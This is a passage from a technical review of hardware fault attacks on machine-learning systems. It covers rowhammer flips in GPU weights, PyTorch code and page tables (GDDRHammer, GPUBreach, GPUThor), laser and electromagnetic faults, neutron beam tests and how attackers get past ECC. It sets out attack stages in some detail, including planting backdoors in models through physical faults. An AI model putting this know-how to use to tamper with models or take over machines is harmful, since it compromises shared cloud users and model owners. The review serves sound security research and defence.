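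The table reports the worst of 50 positions, so it doesn't show what a typical flip does. For D1, Lin and colleagues also report that the largest drop in accuracy, averaged over the five models, was 20% of the original value after two positions and more than 99% after eight. If half of all weights were vulnerable, as *Terminal Brain Damage* found for most FP32 models, two random positions would include a vulnerable weight 75% of the time, and eight would do so 99.6% of the time. The result for eight positions fits this well, but the result for two is much lower than expected, perhaps because an FP16 flip does less damage than an FP32 flip, or because five models are a small sample.

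Trying eight positions takes about five minutes at the speed of these experiments. A real attack could take far longer, because the attacker would have to wait for the victim to load the model again before trying a new position. The attacker would also need a way to tell whether the last flip had worked, such as sending the model a few queries.

The experiment confirms that a single physical flip can ruin a model on a graphics card, as expected from the simulations. But the attackers moved the model around in memory until the vulnerable cell held a weight that mattered, rather than choosing which weight to change. This works only when changing any one of a large share of the weights would ruin the model. An attack such as *TFL*, which needs to flip several particular bits, would not have been possible with those eight cells.

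### Flips in program code

A language model that runs on a GPU also depends on software that runs on the CPU. On many servers, this software uses just-in-time (JIT) compilation to turn the model's calculations into efficient GPU programs, which it stores for reuse. For each step of an answer, it selects a stored program and sends the work to the GPU. *JITterFlip* describes an attack on the code that selects these programs.

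The code uses a conditional branch, an instruction that sends the program down one of two paths depending on a test. One bit of the instruction determines which result leads to which path, so flipping it makes the program take the wrong path. If the program then fails to send some of the work to the GPU, the model produces gibberish. If it ignores a stored GPU program that it could have reused, the answer is correct but takes much longer.

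The researchers found 36,861 conditional branches in the relevant parts of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. They ranked the branches by how likely each was to corrupt the model's output or slow the model down, then tested the top 20 for each effect by changing the bits in software. Five branches corrupted the output and ten slowed the model down. They also tested three random sets of 20 branches and found none that had either effect.

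They then used rowhammer to carry out the attack on a desktop computer with an Intel i3-10100 processor, 16 GB of DDR4 memory without ECC and an Nvidia RTX 3090. The attacker's program had no special privileges, and the attacker needed to know the PyTorch software but nothing about the model. Each attack flipped one bit, and the two effects shown in the table came from separate flips. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

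| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Response time before | Response time after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.78 | 2,524 | 0.85 s | 105.9 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.12 | 120 million | 0.79 s | 76.5 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.92 | 411 million | 0.73 s | 77.9 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.04 | 14,600 | 1.05 s | 107.3 s |

The tests were small, with response times measured on a single fixed request for each model and the perplexities of the last two models measured on three multiple-choice questions. The effects are so large that the small samples hardly matter. In the slow runs, the models produced exactly the same words as before, so someone checking only the answers would have found nothing wrong.

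It is less clear how often an attacker could find a suitable memory cell. A page of program code needs the same kind of match as a page of weights, and the researchers recorded only 137 flips on the desktop. By the formula used earlier for weights, the chance of a match is about 0.2% for one exact bit, 1% for any of the five branches that corrupt output, and 2% for any of the ten that slow the model down, so 137 known flips would usually not be enough. The researchers found matches for both effects, so they were either lucky or working with flips that were not spread evenly.

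However, an attacker who finds a match can use it against many models. Five of the ten branches that slow a model worked on all four models, as did one of the five that corrupt output. Fine-tuning a model doesn't change PyTorch's code, but a new version of PyTorch might, and the attacker would then have to repeat the analysis.

Like FrameFlip and the attack on compiled models mentioned earlier, this attack leaves every weight intact, so experiments that change only weights don't cover it. *JITterFlip* lists both earlier attacks as working rowhammer attacks on CPU memory, but they can only make the model's answers worse because they corrupt the code that does its arithmetic.

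### Flips in page tables

The most powerful attacks target page tables. A program uses virtual addresses, and a page table translates them into physical locations in memory. Because each program has its own table, one program normally can't read or change another's data. A GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory, so an attacker may be able to corrupt them with rowhammer.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu and colleagues did this on an A6000 with ECC off, in a machine with an AMD server processor. Their program had only the rights of an ordinary user. The attack has three stages:

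1. The attacker creates so many page tables that one of them lands on a flippable cell. The GPU's software normally keeps page tables away from users' data, but with enough of them they spill over into the same area.
2. Hammering flips a bit in an entry of that table. The entry used to point to the attacker's own data, and it now points to another of the attacker's page tables.
3. The attacker can now edit this second table like ordinary data and make it point anywhere in the GPU's memory. Each entry also records whether an address is in GPU or CPU memory, so the attacker can change that too and gain access to all of the computer's main memory.

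Once the researchers knew which cells would flip, the attack took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials. To demonstrate it, they read and changed a secret that another program kept in CPU memory.

The attack needs just one flip, and it can use a fairly large share of the flippable cells. A page-table entry has 128 bits, and a flip in any of 16 of them moves the address by a useful amount. The rows that the attacker hammers must also lie in a different 2 MB block from the page table. Hu and colleagues calculated that at least 4.7% of flips would meet both conditions and found that 9.2% did. A random flippable cell was therefore more likely to be useful for taking over the machine than for ruining a model, since only one of the 16 bits in an FP16 weight (6.25%) is the top exponent bit, and that bit also has to flip from 0 to 1.

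This also explains why the attack became practical only when researchers learned to produce more flips. At a rate of 9.2%, the eight flips in *GPUHammer* would include 0.7 usable ones on average. The 379 that Hu and colleagues found in the same amount of memory would include about 35.

A separate team developed GeForge, which corrupts the page directory, the structure the GPU uses to find its page tables. According to a press report that Schneier quotes, the demonstration on an RTX 3060 ended with a root shell, a command line with full control of the computer.

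Both attacks reach CPU memory only if the computer's input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is off. The IOMMU restricts which parts of CPU memory a device such as a GPU can access. According to the same press report, it is off by default.

*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that also corrupts GPU page tables but takes over the computer even with the IOMMU on. It comes from the researchers behind *GPUHammer*, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some CPU memory, including buffers that belong to Nvidia's driver, the software through which the operating system controls the card. In an explanation quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the researchers say the attack corrupts data in those buffers to trigger bugs in the driver, which runs with the highest privileges. The attacker then uses these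 bugs to open a root shell.

| Attack | Card | What the flip corrupts | IOMMU | Demonstrated result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GDDRHammer* (Hu and colleagues) | RTX A6000 | Page table | Must be off to reach CPU memory | Read and changed GPU and CPU memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 | Page directory | Must be off to reach CPU memory | Root shell |
| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000 | Page table | Can be on | Root shell |

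heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that *GDDRHammer* doesn't lead to a root shell, while the researchers behind *GDDRHammer* claim complete control of the machine. The disagreement seems to be about what the researchers demonstrated rather than what is possible, since anyone who can change all of a computer's memory can give themselves full privileges.

ECC was off in the *GDDRHammer* experiments, and heise online describes turning it on as a helpful but incomplete protection against *GPUBreach*.

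### When an attacker can write anywhere

The IOMMU makes little difference to an attacker who targets a model on a graphics card. It protects the computer's main memory, but the weights are in the GPU's memory, which all three attacks reach first. An attacker may therefore still take control of the model even if the server owner protects the rest of the computer by turning on the IOMMU and installing a driver without the bugs.

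Page-table attacks also remove most of the conditions that make it hard to flip a particular weight bit. The attacker corrupts one of their own page tables, so the victim's weights don't have to be on a flippable cell or even in the same bank as one. The attacker also doesn't depend on how the victim's software reuses memory. After the one physical flip, every change to the model is an ordinary write, which can set any bit to 0 or 1 and causes no collateral flips.

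An attacker who gains write access by flipping one bit in a page table could make all 172,891 changes for the BadNet backdoor with a short program, although real memory could supply only 33 of them as physical flips. For this attacker, BadNet is about as hard as the one-flip *SBFA* attack, because both depend on the same page-table flip. The number of flips in an emulated attack is therefore almost meaningless as a measure of difficulty, and a defence that only raises that number would add almost nothing to the attacker's work.

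Emulated results can also describe a real attack quite accurately, because an attacker with write access would overwrite weights exactly as the researcher's software does. The assumption in most emulated studies that the attacker can change any bit at will is otherwise unrealistic, but it holds here. If anything, it is too weak, because an attacker who can write anywhere has no reason to stop at a few bits. They could replace whole layers, or load a different model of the same size that they had trained to misbehave.

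The usual assumption that the attacker knows the weights also becomes easier to meet. According to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, the *GPUBreach* researchers say they could read a language model's weights from GPU memory. An attacker could copy a private model this way, search the copy for useful changes and then write them into the original.

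Attackers may not need to change the weights. The same researchers changed one branch in the GPU code of cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, and cut accuracy from 80% to 0% in one example. They describe this as stealthier than tampering with weights. The change isn't specific to one model, since many models use the same library.

These demonstrations lowered accuracy and leaked weights. An attacker with write access should also be able to make a targeted change to a language model, and it would be surprising if this failed, but this is still an inference. The attacker also needs to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, and the card must have vulnerable memory. This is most likely in a cloud where customers share GPUs. Google, which runs such a cloud, paid the *GPUBreach* researchers a $600 reward, and heise online takes the small sum as a sign that Google doesn't consider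 the danger very high.

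## Physical faults with other causes, and how well software injection predicts them

Cosmic rays can also flip bits. They produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits a chip can change a stored bit or disturb a calculation. Engineers who design supercomputers and computers for cars need to know how often this happens. They usually inject faults in software, as researchers who study bit-flip attacks do, because it is inexpensive and they can see exactly where each fault went. They have also checked the results against physical faults by running GPUs in a particle beam.

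### Testing GPUs in a neutron beam

A beam test exposes hardware to neutrons at a much higher rate than occurs naturally. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (2021), Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues tested Nvidia GPUs at laboratories in Britain and the United States. The beams deliver about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre every second, compared with about 13 an hour at sea level. The researchers estimated that 1,224 hours of testing was equivalent to more than 13 million years of natural exposure.

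During the test, the GPU runs a program with a known correct output. A neutron may have no visible effect, crash or hang the program, or cause silent data corruption, where the program finishes normally with a wrong output. Dividing the number of errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre gives a rate that can be scaled down to natural conditions. The scaling works only if two neutrons almost never disturb the same run, so the researchers kept errors below one per 1,000 runs.

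The beam hits the whole chip, including parts that no program can reach, but it doesn't show which part failed. With software injection, the location of the fault is known, but parts of the chip are out of reach. The two tools in the 2021 tests flip one bit in the result of a single instruction while a program runs on an ordinary GPU. They can't reach the circuits that schedule work or move data around. Emulated weight flips are even further from the hardware. According to *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), injecting faults into instructions reflects how a GPU works, while injecting them into weights or intermediate results does not. Simulating the circuits themselves would be more accurate, but *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) estimates that one matrix-multiplication test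 would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years.

Beam tests of GPUs often leave out the DRAM, where the weights are stored. In the 2022 tests, the beam was narrow enough to miss the DRAM on the older card, a Tesla K40. On the newer V100, the DRAM is too close to the processor to avoid, so the researchers tested that card only with ECC on. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) describes K40 tests in which the beam also hit only the GPU chip. The results therefore mostly concern faults in calculations and in the small memories on the processor chip.

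### How close the predictions came

A software injector makes a fault happen and records whether it spoils the output. It can't tell anyone how often such faults occur. In 2021, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore combined injection with physical measurements. In simplified form, they calculated

predicted error rate = sum over all resources of (amount used × chance that a fault spoils the output × raw fault rate)

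where a resource is a type of arithmetic unit or memory. Software injection supplied the second factor. The third came from the beam, which the researchers aimed at GPUs running small programs that repeat one kind of instruction. They also adjusted for how busy each program keeps the GPU. So they were testing whether injection can predict how error rates differ between programs once a beam has set the scale. This is a much easier test than predicting error rates from software alone.

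The table compares the predictions with the beam results for whole programs. A positive number means the measured rate was higher than the prediction by that factor, and a negative number means the prediction was too high. The K40 has two averages for silent corruption because the researchers used both injection tools on it.

| GPU | ECC | Silent corruption, average difference | Crashes, average difference |
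| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K40 | Off | 0.5 and 1.8 | 120 |
| K40 | On | 7.9 and 2.7 | 629 |
| V100 | Off | −2.2 | 60 |
| V100 | On | 10.2 | 46,700 |

The researchers describe the predictions for silent corruption as close enough, with most off by less than a factor of five. Averaging hides some of the error because overestimates and underestimates cancel. On the K40 with ECC off, for example, the measured rate for the object detector YOLOv2 was 12 times the prediction, while the prediction for its successor, YOLOv3, was 7 times too high. A prediction for a single network could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The predictions were too low in 25 of 38 cases.

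The predictions were too low mainly because the injectors missed many places where a fault can start. They were far too low for two programs that use the GPU inefficiently, probably because more of those programs' errors came from managing threads and memory than from arithmetic. The predictions were worse on average with ECC on. With ECC off, most errors came from flips in on-chip memory, which the method included. ECC removed most of those errors, so a larger share of the remaining ones came from sources that the method ignored.

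The injector couldn't alter 16-bit arithmetic on the V100, so the researchers used its 32-bit results instead. This worked for most programs, but it led to the largest overestimate, a factor of 27, for a heat simulation. That program repeats its calculation many times, which probably smooths out a wrong value.

The predictions were useless for crashes. Crashes can start in the scheduler, in the instruction cache, or while the CPU and GPU are synchronising, and an injector that changes the results of arithmetic can't cause most of these. ECC also stops a program when it finds an error it can't repair. *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues, 2022) also lists illegal memory accesses as a source of crashes under the beam.

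### How harmful the errors are

A wrong output doesn't always matter. For example, an object detector may give slightly different confidence scores and still find every pedestrian. In their 2022 study of neural networks, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore counted a silent error as harmful only if it changed what the network detected or classified. With ECC on, 21% of the silent errors in the 16-bit version of YOLOv3 and 27% of those in the 32-bit version were harmful.

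Single flips in software gave far too low a figure because they corrupted fewer numbers than real faults did. In matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's work, flipping one bit in the result of one instruction corrupted exactly one number in the output matrix. Under the beam, a single neutron usually corrupted several numbers, often a whole rectangular block. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, so a fault in the circuit that manages a group can corrupt the results of all 32.

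The researchers then added three other kinds of software fault. One replaced a single result with a random value. The other two replaced the results in every thread of a group, one with random values and the other with zeros. Across all four kinds, the rate of harmful errors was 3.5 times the rate with single flips alone in the 16-bit version and 8.7 times in the 32-bit version, which was close to the rate under the beam.

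The experiment shows convincingly that single flips are too mild a model of neutron damage, but the match is weaker evidence that this particular mixture of faults is the right one. The researchers injected 2,000 faults of each of the four kinds, although nothing suggests that the four are equally common in a real GPU. They also ran the injections only on video frames that had produced harmful errors under the beam, and such frames may be unusually easy to disturb.

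The paper gives the rate of silent errors with on-chip ECC on as 14% to 22% "less than" the rate with it off, but the rate more likely fell to between 14% and 22% of its former level. In the older detector YOLOv1, the harmful share of these errors rose from 8% to 61% with ECC on. If the overall rate had fallen by only 14% to 22%, ECC would have made harmful errors about six times as common. On the more likely reading, harmful errors stayed at roughly the same level while most of the harmless ones disappeared. ECC on these cards repairs flips in registers and caches, but not mistakes in scheduling or arithmetic, which are more likely to corrupt many numbers at once.

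### Faults from lasers, electromagnetic pulses and voltage

Neutrons strike at random, but someone with access to a device can aim a disturbance. *DeepLaser* (2018), an early laser attack on a neural network, ranks changes to the voltage or clock signal as the most basic technique, electromagnetic pulses as more precise and lasers as the most precise. *SoK* (2025) explains that a laser can flip single bits because it affects only a tiny area, while voltage and clock faults often disturb the whole system.

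*Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (Dumont, Hector and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the most direct comparisons between planned and physical bit changes. The researchers attacked a Cortex-M3 microcontroller, a small low-power processor with 128 kB of flash memory for its program and the model's weights. They had cut away the chip's packaging, knew every weight and had added a timing signal to the program. They describe themselves as acting as security evaluators, who can assume more access than a real attacker would have.

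The laser could change a 0 to a 1 as the processor read a weight, but not a 1 to a 0. Rowhammer flips are also usually restricted in direction. The bit stored in flash stayed as it was, so the laser had to fire again each time the processor read the weight. In SRAM, the type of memory used for caches and registers, a laser can flip the stored bit itself, according to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021).

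The target was a digit-recognition network with 620 8-bit weights and an accuracy of 92%. Dumont and colleagues adapted the search by Rakin and colleagues so that it chose only bits that were 0 and that the laser could reach from one position. They then tested the chosen bits in software and with the laser, and the two accuracy curves were almost the same. With the laser, five changed bits cut accuracy to 39% and ten cut it to 25%, after which further faults made no difference. The laser did slightly more damage than the simulation predicted, and they suspect that its spot was wide enough to affect neighbouring cells. If so, the extra faults were the laser's equivalent of collateral flips.

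Software predicted this physical attack well, but only after the researchers had measured the laser's limits and built them into the search. The network is also tiny. The researchers expect the method to work on larger models, and they see the memory layout of more complex chips as the main obstacle.

Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) list 17 earlier physical attacks on neural networks in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, and rate the faults as reproducible in only five. Twelve of the attacks were on microcontrollers, four on programmable chips called FPGAs and one on a USB accelerator, with none on a data-centre GPU. Many of the attacks made the processor skip an instruction without changing the weights.

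Hommes and colleagues' attack uses electromagnetic pulses or voltage changes on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The attacker plants a backdoor in the model before it reaches the device. The trigger is a particular wrong value inside the network, which a physical fault produces while the model is running. When the fault succeeded, the backdoor gave the chosen answer at least 95% of the time on two sets of small images. Hommes and colleagues first measured which faults the chip produces reliably, then designed the backdoor around them. Roy and colleagues did much the same with rowhammer when they planned for every flip in a memory page.

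The table shows how access and precision vary between devices.

| Device | Fault | Access needed | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cortex-M3 microcontroller | Laser | Opened chip, full knowledge of the model | One or two neighbouring bits, from 0 to 1 only |
| Cortex-M4 microcontroller | Electromagnetic or voltage | Physical access, plus a model altered in advance | A reproducible change to a chosen value |
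| Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 | Electromagnetic | Physical access, no knowledge of the model | 21% of attempts succeeded in changing the classification |
| FPGAs | Mostly clock | Often the hardware design and control of its clock | Usually coarse |
| GPU in a host computer | Voltage and frequency | Control of the host's power-management interface | Random faults during a calculation |

The figure for the Intel stick gives little information about what the pulses changed inside it. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that an earlier study of this device did not establish which parts of the chip were sensitive, whether faults lasted beyond one answer, or how much temperature and day-to-day variation affected the results.

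The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes the GPU attack in the last row. The attacker makes the GPU run outside its safe range of voltage and frequency until it miscalculates. A later attack that searched for sensitive points in an image classifier cut accuracy by an average of 69.1%. These attacks need no contact with the chip, but anyone with enough control over a server to carry them out could probably tamper with the model more easily.

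Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) report in *FATCAT* that physical faults on small embedded GPU modules often matched their software simulations. An attacker is more likely to get physical access to a device that its owner carries around or leaves unattended than to a server in a data centre, where the operator can keep strangers out. These results are therefore weak evidence about the danger to a model on an A100 or H100.

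### Neutrons and large training runs

Beam tests don't directly show how often errors occur across thousands of GPUs. Both comparisons by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues give only relative rates, because absolute rates are commercially sensitive. The 2021 paper does cite a general figure for on-chip memory of 10^−16 to 10^−15 errors per bit per hour. It uses this to estimate that a GPU with a billion such bits would have at most one error in a million hours.

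Across 10,000 of these GPUs in one training run, that would mean a flipped bit every 100 to 1,000 hours. ECC would repair most of these flips, and many of the rest would have no effect. The estimate leaves out the DRAM and the logic circuits, and it assumes an older manufacturing process. In the 2021 tests, the newer V100's registers had roughly a tenth of the K40's error rate for the same amount of memory.

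Besides neutrons, aging, small manufacturing differences between chips, and changes in temperature and voltage can cause errors in working machines. A marginal chip can make the same error repeatedly, unlike a neutron, so a large fleet could have many more silent errors than a beam test predicts. Errors can also have longer-lasting effects in training, where a wrong result can enter a weight update and remain in the finished model, than when a model is answering a question, where it spoils that answer.

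### Random faults and chosen ones

Tests with random physical faults, like tests with random flips in software, reveal little about the faults an attacker would choose, and making the tests bigger hardly helps. The 2021 study injected more than 50,000 faults for each GPU design. If someone flipped 50,000 random weight bits in Qwen3-14B, the chance of hitting even one of the 40 ruinous flips that *SBFA* found would be about 1 in 120,000.

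In the laser tests on physical hardware, choosing which weights to target meant that fewer changed bits were needed to do similar damage. When Dumont and colleagues fired at every weight within reach of one laser position, the largest loss of accuracy was 65.5 points, which took 25 changed bits. When they used the search to choose the weights, ten changed bits reduced accuracy by about as much.

The beam results are still useful for judging emulated attacks, because they show when a software fault is a fair substitute for a physical one. A single flip was a poor substitute for a neutron striking a scheduler, which corrupts many values at once, but it worked well for a laser fault once the researchers had allowed for the laser's direction and reach. Rowhammer is closer to the laser case because it changes stored bits, as emulation does. The large errors in the beam predictions are therefore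 a reason not to use weight flips as a general test of whether a model would survive faulty hardware, but they don't cast doubt on the damage a simulation shows for a given weight flip.

*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) describes a way of encoding weights so that an attacker has to flip several bits to make a change that previously took one. In tests, this raised the number of flips needed by up to 12.4 times for 8-bit weights. The paper assumes an attacker who can flip any chosen bit in data memory, which is more than rowhammer normally allows. It presents the method as protection against lasers and electromagnetic pulses as well as rowhammer.

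However, they also assume that the attacker can't tamper with the routine that decodes the weights, because it would normally be in flash memory. This assumption is reasonable against rowhammer, which affects DRAM, but much less safe against a laser, which can alter data as a microcontroller reads it from flash, or against the many physical attacks that skip instructions.

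## What error-correcting memory stops and what gets through

*DeepHammer*, *BridgeHammer* and *GPUHammer* all attacked memory whose error correction was missing or off. Turning on error correction stops every attack on graphics memory before *GPUThor*, according to Lin and colleagues. But engineers designed error-correcting codes for rare accidents such as cosmic-ray strikes, which almost never flip two bits in the same small block. Rowhammer can flip several bits in one block together, and can do so again after a repair.

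### A SECDED code small enough to check by hand

Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues write in *Exploiting Correcting Codes* that modern memory adds one bit to a code Richard Hamming studied. The smallest version protects four data bits with four check bits.

Number the first seven positions from 1 to 7. The data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each of these three check bits makes the number of ones even in one group of positions:

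- Group 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2 contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 4 contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The eighth bit makes the number of ones in the whole word even. To store the data 1011, the memory writes 0110011 followed by 0.

When the memory reads the word back, it counts the ones in each group again. If the bit at position 5 has flipped, groups 1 and 4 each contain an odd number of ones, and 1 + 4 gives the position to repair. This works for any single flip because every position belongs to a different combination of groups.

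If the bits at positions 5 and 6 both flip, group 4 stays even because it contains both, while groups 1 and 2 become odd. That pattern points to position 3, which hasn't flipped. Without the eighth bit, the memory would flip position 3 and turn two errors into three. With the eighth bit, the whole word still has an even number of ones, which can't happen after a single flip, so the memory reports an error that it can't repair.

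The code fails when three bits flip. If positions 4, 5 and 6 flip, all three groups and the whole word become odd, as they would if only position 7 had flipped. The memory then changes position 7, records a successful repair and returns the wrong data.

| Flipped positions | Odd groups | Ones in the whole word | What the memory does | Data returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1, 4 | Odd | Repairs position 5 | 1011 (correct) |
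| 5, 6 | 1, 2 | Even | Reports an uncorrectable error | Nothing reliable |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4 | Odd | "Repairs" position 7 | 1100 (wrong) |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | None | Even | Nothing | 1100 (wrong) |

Real memory uses longer blocks, typically with eight check bits for every 64 data bits. Some triple flips in these blocks point to a position that doesn't exist, so the memory can detect them. The others cause silent data corruption.

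### Error correction in the controller and in the chip

*ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang et al., 2025) distinguishes several places where a computer can do this checking. On servers, the memory controller calculates check bits for everything it writes, stores them in an extra chip on the memory module and tests them on every read. Cheaper systems keep the check bits in the same chips as the data, which slows memory down. In both cases the controller detects the error, so it can log it or stop the machine.

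On-die ECC corrects errors inside the memory chip. Manufacturers added it to LPDDR4 and DDR5 because cells have become so small that some are unreliable, and correcting the errors lets them sell more of the chips they make. The chip doesn't report these corrections to the rest of the computer, so a machine can have on-die ECC and still lack the kind that alerts its owner to errors.

### How attackers got past ECC in CPU memory

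For several years, many researchers expected ECC to limit rowhammer to crashing machines. An attacker would need at least three flips in one block to get past ECC, and would probably cause a double flip first and crash the machine. *Copy-on-Flip*, which proposes a software defence built on ECC memory, says that ECC "seemed to provide the best of both worlds" because servers already had it.

In 2019 Cojocar and colleagues showed how to avoid the crash on servers with DDR3 memory. Their attack, ECCploit, relies on the fact that a weak cell flips only when it holds a particular value. The attacker first finds weak cells one at a time, with the rest of the block holding values that can't flip. ECC repairs each flip, but the repair takes extra time, which an ordinary program can measure. Reading a repaired word took hundreds of times longer than usual on one machine and only about 1% longer on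 another, but even that was enough to detect. Once the attacker has found a suitable set of weak cells in one block, a final round of hammering flips three or four of them together, skipping the two-flip state that would cause a crash.

The researchers also had to work out which sets of flips would get through, because processor makers keep their error-correcting codes secret. They short-circuited pins on the memory socket with syringe needles to inject known errors, and moved chilled memory modules between machines to read the stored check bits. On an AMD server, three flips within 16 bytes could pass unnoticed if one of them hit a check bit. On an Intel server, it took four flips within 8 bytes if the software responded properly to errors. With a default Debian installation, two were enough, because the server didn't crash on uncorrectable errors and the operating system didn't report them.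 The strength of ECC therefore depends on both the code and what the computer does after it detects an error.

Suitable sets of weak cells were rare in the ECC modules that the researchers bought. Only one of four chip makers' modules had any that worked on both machines, and these appeared in 0.06% to 0.12% of rows when the software responded properly. Rates varied far more across the 14 desktop modules in a published database of flips, where the AMD three-flip pattern appeared in 51% of the rows on one module and in none on several others. Loeb reports in *Rowhammer Vulnerability Can Bypass ECC Memory Chips* that the attack takes 32 minutes at best and up to a week on a busy machine.

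Kamadan and colleagues attacked newer Intel servers with DDR4 memory, which also has the TRR defence. They tested 30 server modules made by Hynix. All 30 had flips on a laboratory test board, and 24 had flips in a server with ECC temporarily disabled.

The code on these servers can correct more errors than SECDED. It treats 64 bytes as one block and can repair several flips at once if they are all in the same chip, so the server can keep running when a chip fails. The attack exploits this ability. The researchers found 275 sets of four bits in which two bits are in one chip and the others are one each in two other chips. If rowhammer flips only the two bits in separate chips, the controller wrongly treats the first chip as failed. It then flips the two bits in that chip, which produces a valid block with four wrong bits.

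Of the roughly 157,000 pairs of bits in different chips in a block, the controller would misread only about one in 570 if both bits flipped. The rest would cause a crash. The attackers avoided crashes by finding weak cells one at a time, again by measuring how long reads took. Weak cells were so common that 19 of the 24 modules had thousands of usable pairs per gigabyte. After about 2.5 hours, with ECC on and no crash, the attackers produced a flip that programs on the server could see. They then used such flips to corrupt a public key in memory, and the server accepted digital signatures that would have failed verification with the real key.

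The ZenHammer and Phoenix attacks on DDR5 show that on-die ECC alone isn't enough to stop Rowhammer, but they aren't evidence about servers that also check data in the memory controller.

### Double and triple flips on graphics cards

*GPUThor* made the same problem practical on graphics cards by producing far more flips. Lin and colleagues first hammered four banks on each of four cards with ECC off and found about 188,600 flips in total. Of the 16-byte blocks they examined, 387 contained two flips and two contained three. They believe Nvidia's ECC protects data in blocks of this size, so these counts estimate how many blocks with multiple flips ECC would have had to handle.

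We can check whether such a result requires weak cells to be unusually concentrated. If n flips fall independently into N blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about n²/(2N).

| Card | Flips in four banks | Double flips expected by chance | Double flips found | Triple flips found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 | 0 |
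| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 | 0 |

The number of double flips is close to what chance predicts on every card, so it grows roughly with the square of the total number of flips, and the number of triple flips grows with the cube. *GPUHammer* found 22 flips in the same amount of memory on an A6000, which gives an expected 0.000007 double flips. ECC stopped the earlier attacks because they produced so few flips, and any future attack that produces more will get past it more often. Triple flips may be somewhat more common than chance predicts. The A5000 had two, compared with an expected 0.5, and both were packed into 8 bytes.

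Some press reports wrongly attribute these results to cards with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) does so for both the 387 double flips and the two triple flips, and TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) does so for the triple flips. Lin and colleagues did not test three of the four cards with ECC on, because they rented those cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn it on. The Next Web nevertheless claims that the attack took over the host computer with ECC on for all four.

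### An A6000 with ECC on

The researchers owned the A6000, so they could turn on its ECC and hammer four banks again. They recorded 94 detected uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption, which came from three flips in one block. As in the small code above, the ECC decoded the three flips as a single flip and changed a fourth bit that had been correct.

Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU and left the card unusable until someone reset it. The researchers estimate that an attacker who caused an error about once an hour could keep the machine out of service for 5.5 hours a day, assuming a typical cloud repair time of 0.3 hours. They expect the A5000 to fail about every 20 minutes, but they couldn't test this.

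The card also replaces a row that has had an uncorrectable error with one of eight spares in each bank. A ninth error in the same bank makes the card report itself as defective, which happened within 18 hours. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

For about 10 milliseconds after an error is detected, a program already running on the GPU can still read the corrupted data, and the GPU will follow a corrupted page-table entry. The CPU can't start new work on the card during this time.

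Nvidia doesn't publish its error-correcting code, so the researchers tried to infer it from the errors. They concluded that the card stores two check bytes for every 32 bytes of data, with each check byte giving SECDED protection to 16 data bytes. That can't be quite right, because SECDED protection for 16 bytes, or 128 bits, takes nine check bits, and a byte has only eight. To correct any single flip, the check bits need a different combination for an error in each data bit, an error in each check bit and the case of no error. Seven check bits have only 128 combinations, so correction takes eight, which have 256. Detecting every double flip as well takes a ninth, like the extra bit in the small code.

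With eight check bits, some double flips must look like single flips. The check has 255 possible non-zero results, and the code uses 136 of them to identify single flips, one for each bit. Each of the other 119 results can match at most 68 of the 9,180 possible pairs of flips. That leaves at least 1,088 pairs, or about 12%, that the code would treat as single flips.

If double flips fell at random positions, the 94 detected errors should have come with at least a dozen silent ones caused by double flips, but the researchers found none. After a detected error, a block had between 2 and 13 wrong bits, about 5 on average. A code that repairs one bit at a time would have added at most one wrong bit. The real code is probably more complicated than the inferred one, perhaps using all 16 check bits together. Until someone works it out, it will be hard to predict which sets of flips can get through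 on these cards.

### From a memory error to control of the computer

Lin and colleagues then took over the host computer with ECC on, by corrupting GPU page tables as *GPUBreach* had done with ECC off. The attack depends on errors that ECC can't repair, and such an error may stop the GPU within milliseconds. In outline, the attacker has to do three things:

1. Find a set of flips that would change the address in a page-table entry in a useful way, without setting them all off during the search. The researchers did this by testing one weak cell at a time, which took about four days.
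2. Predict where the corrupted entry will point, and arrange for another of the attacker's page tables to be there already. Earlier attacks did this after the flip, but the card doesn't allow new memory allocations after a detected error.
3. Cause the flips and use the second page table to gain access to the rest of memory before the GPU stops. With everything in place, this stage takes less than two minutes, most of it for preparation.

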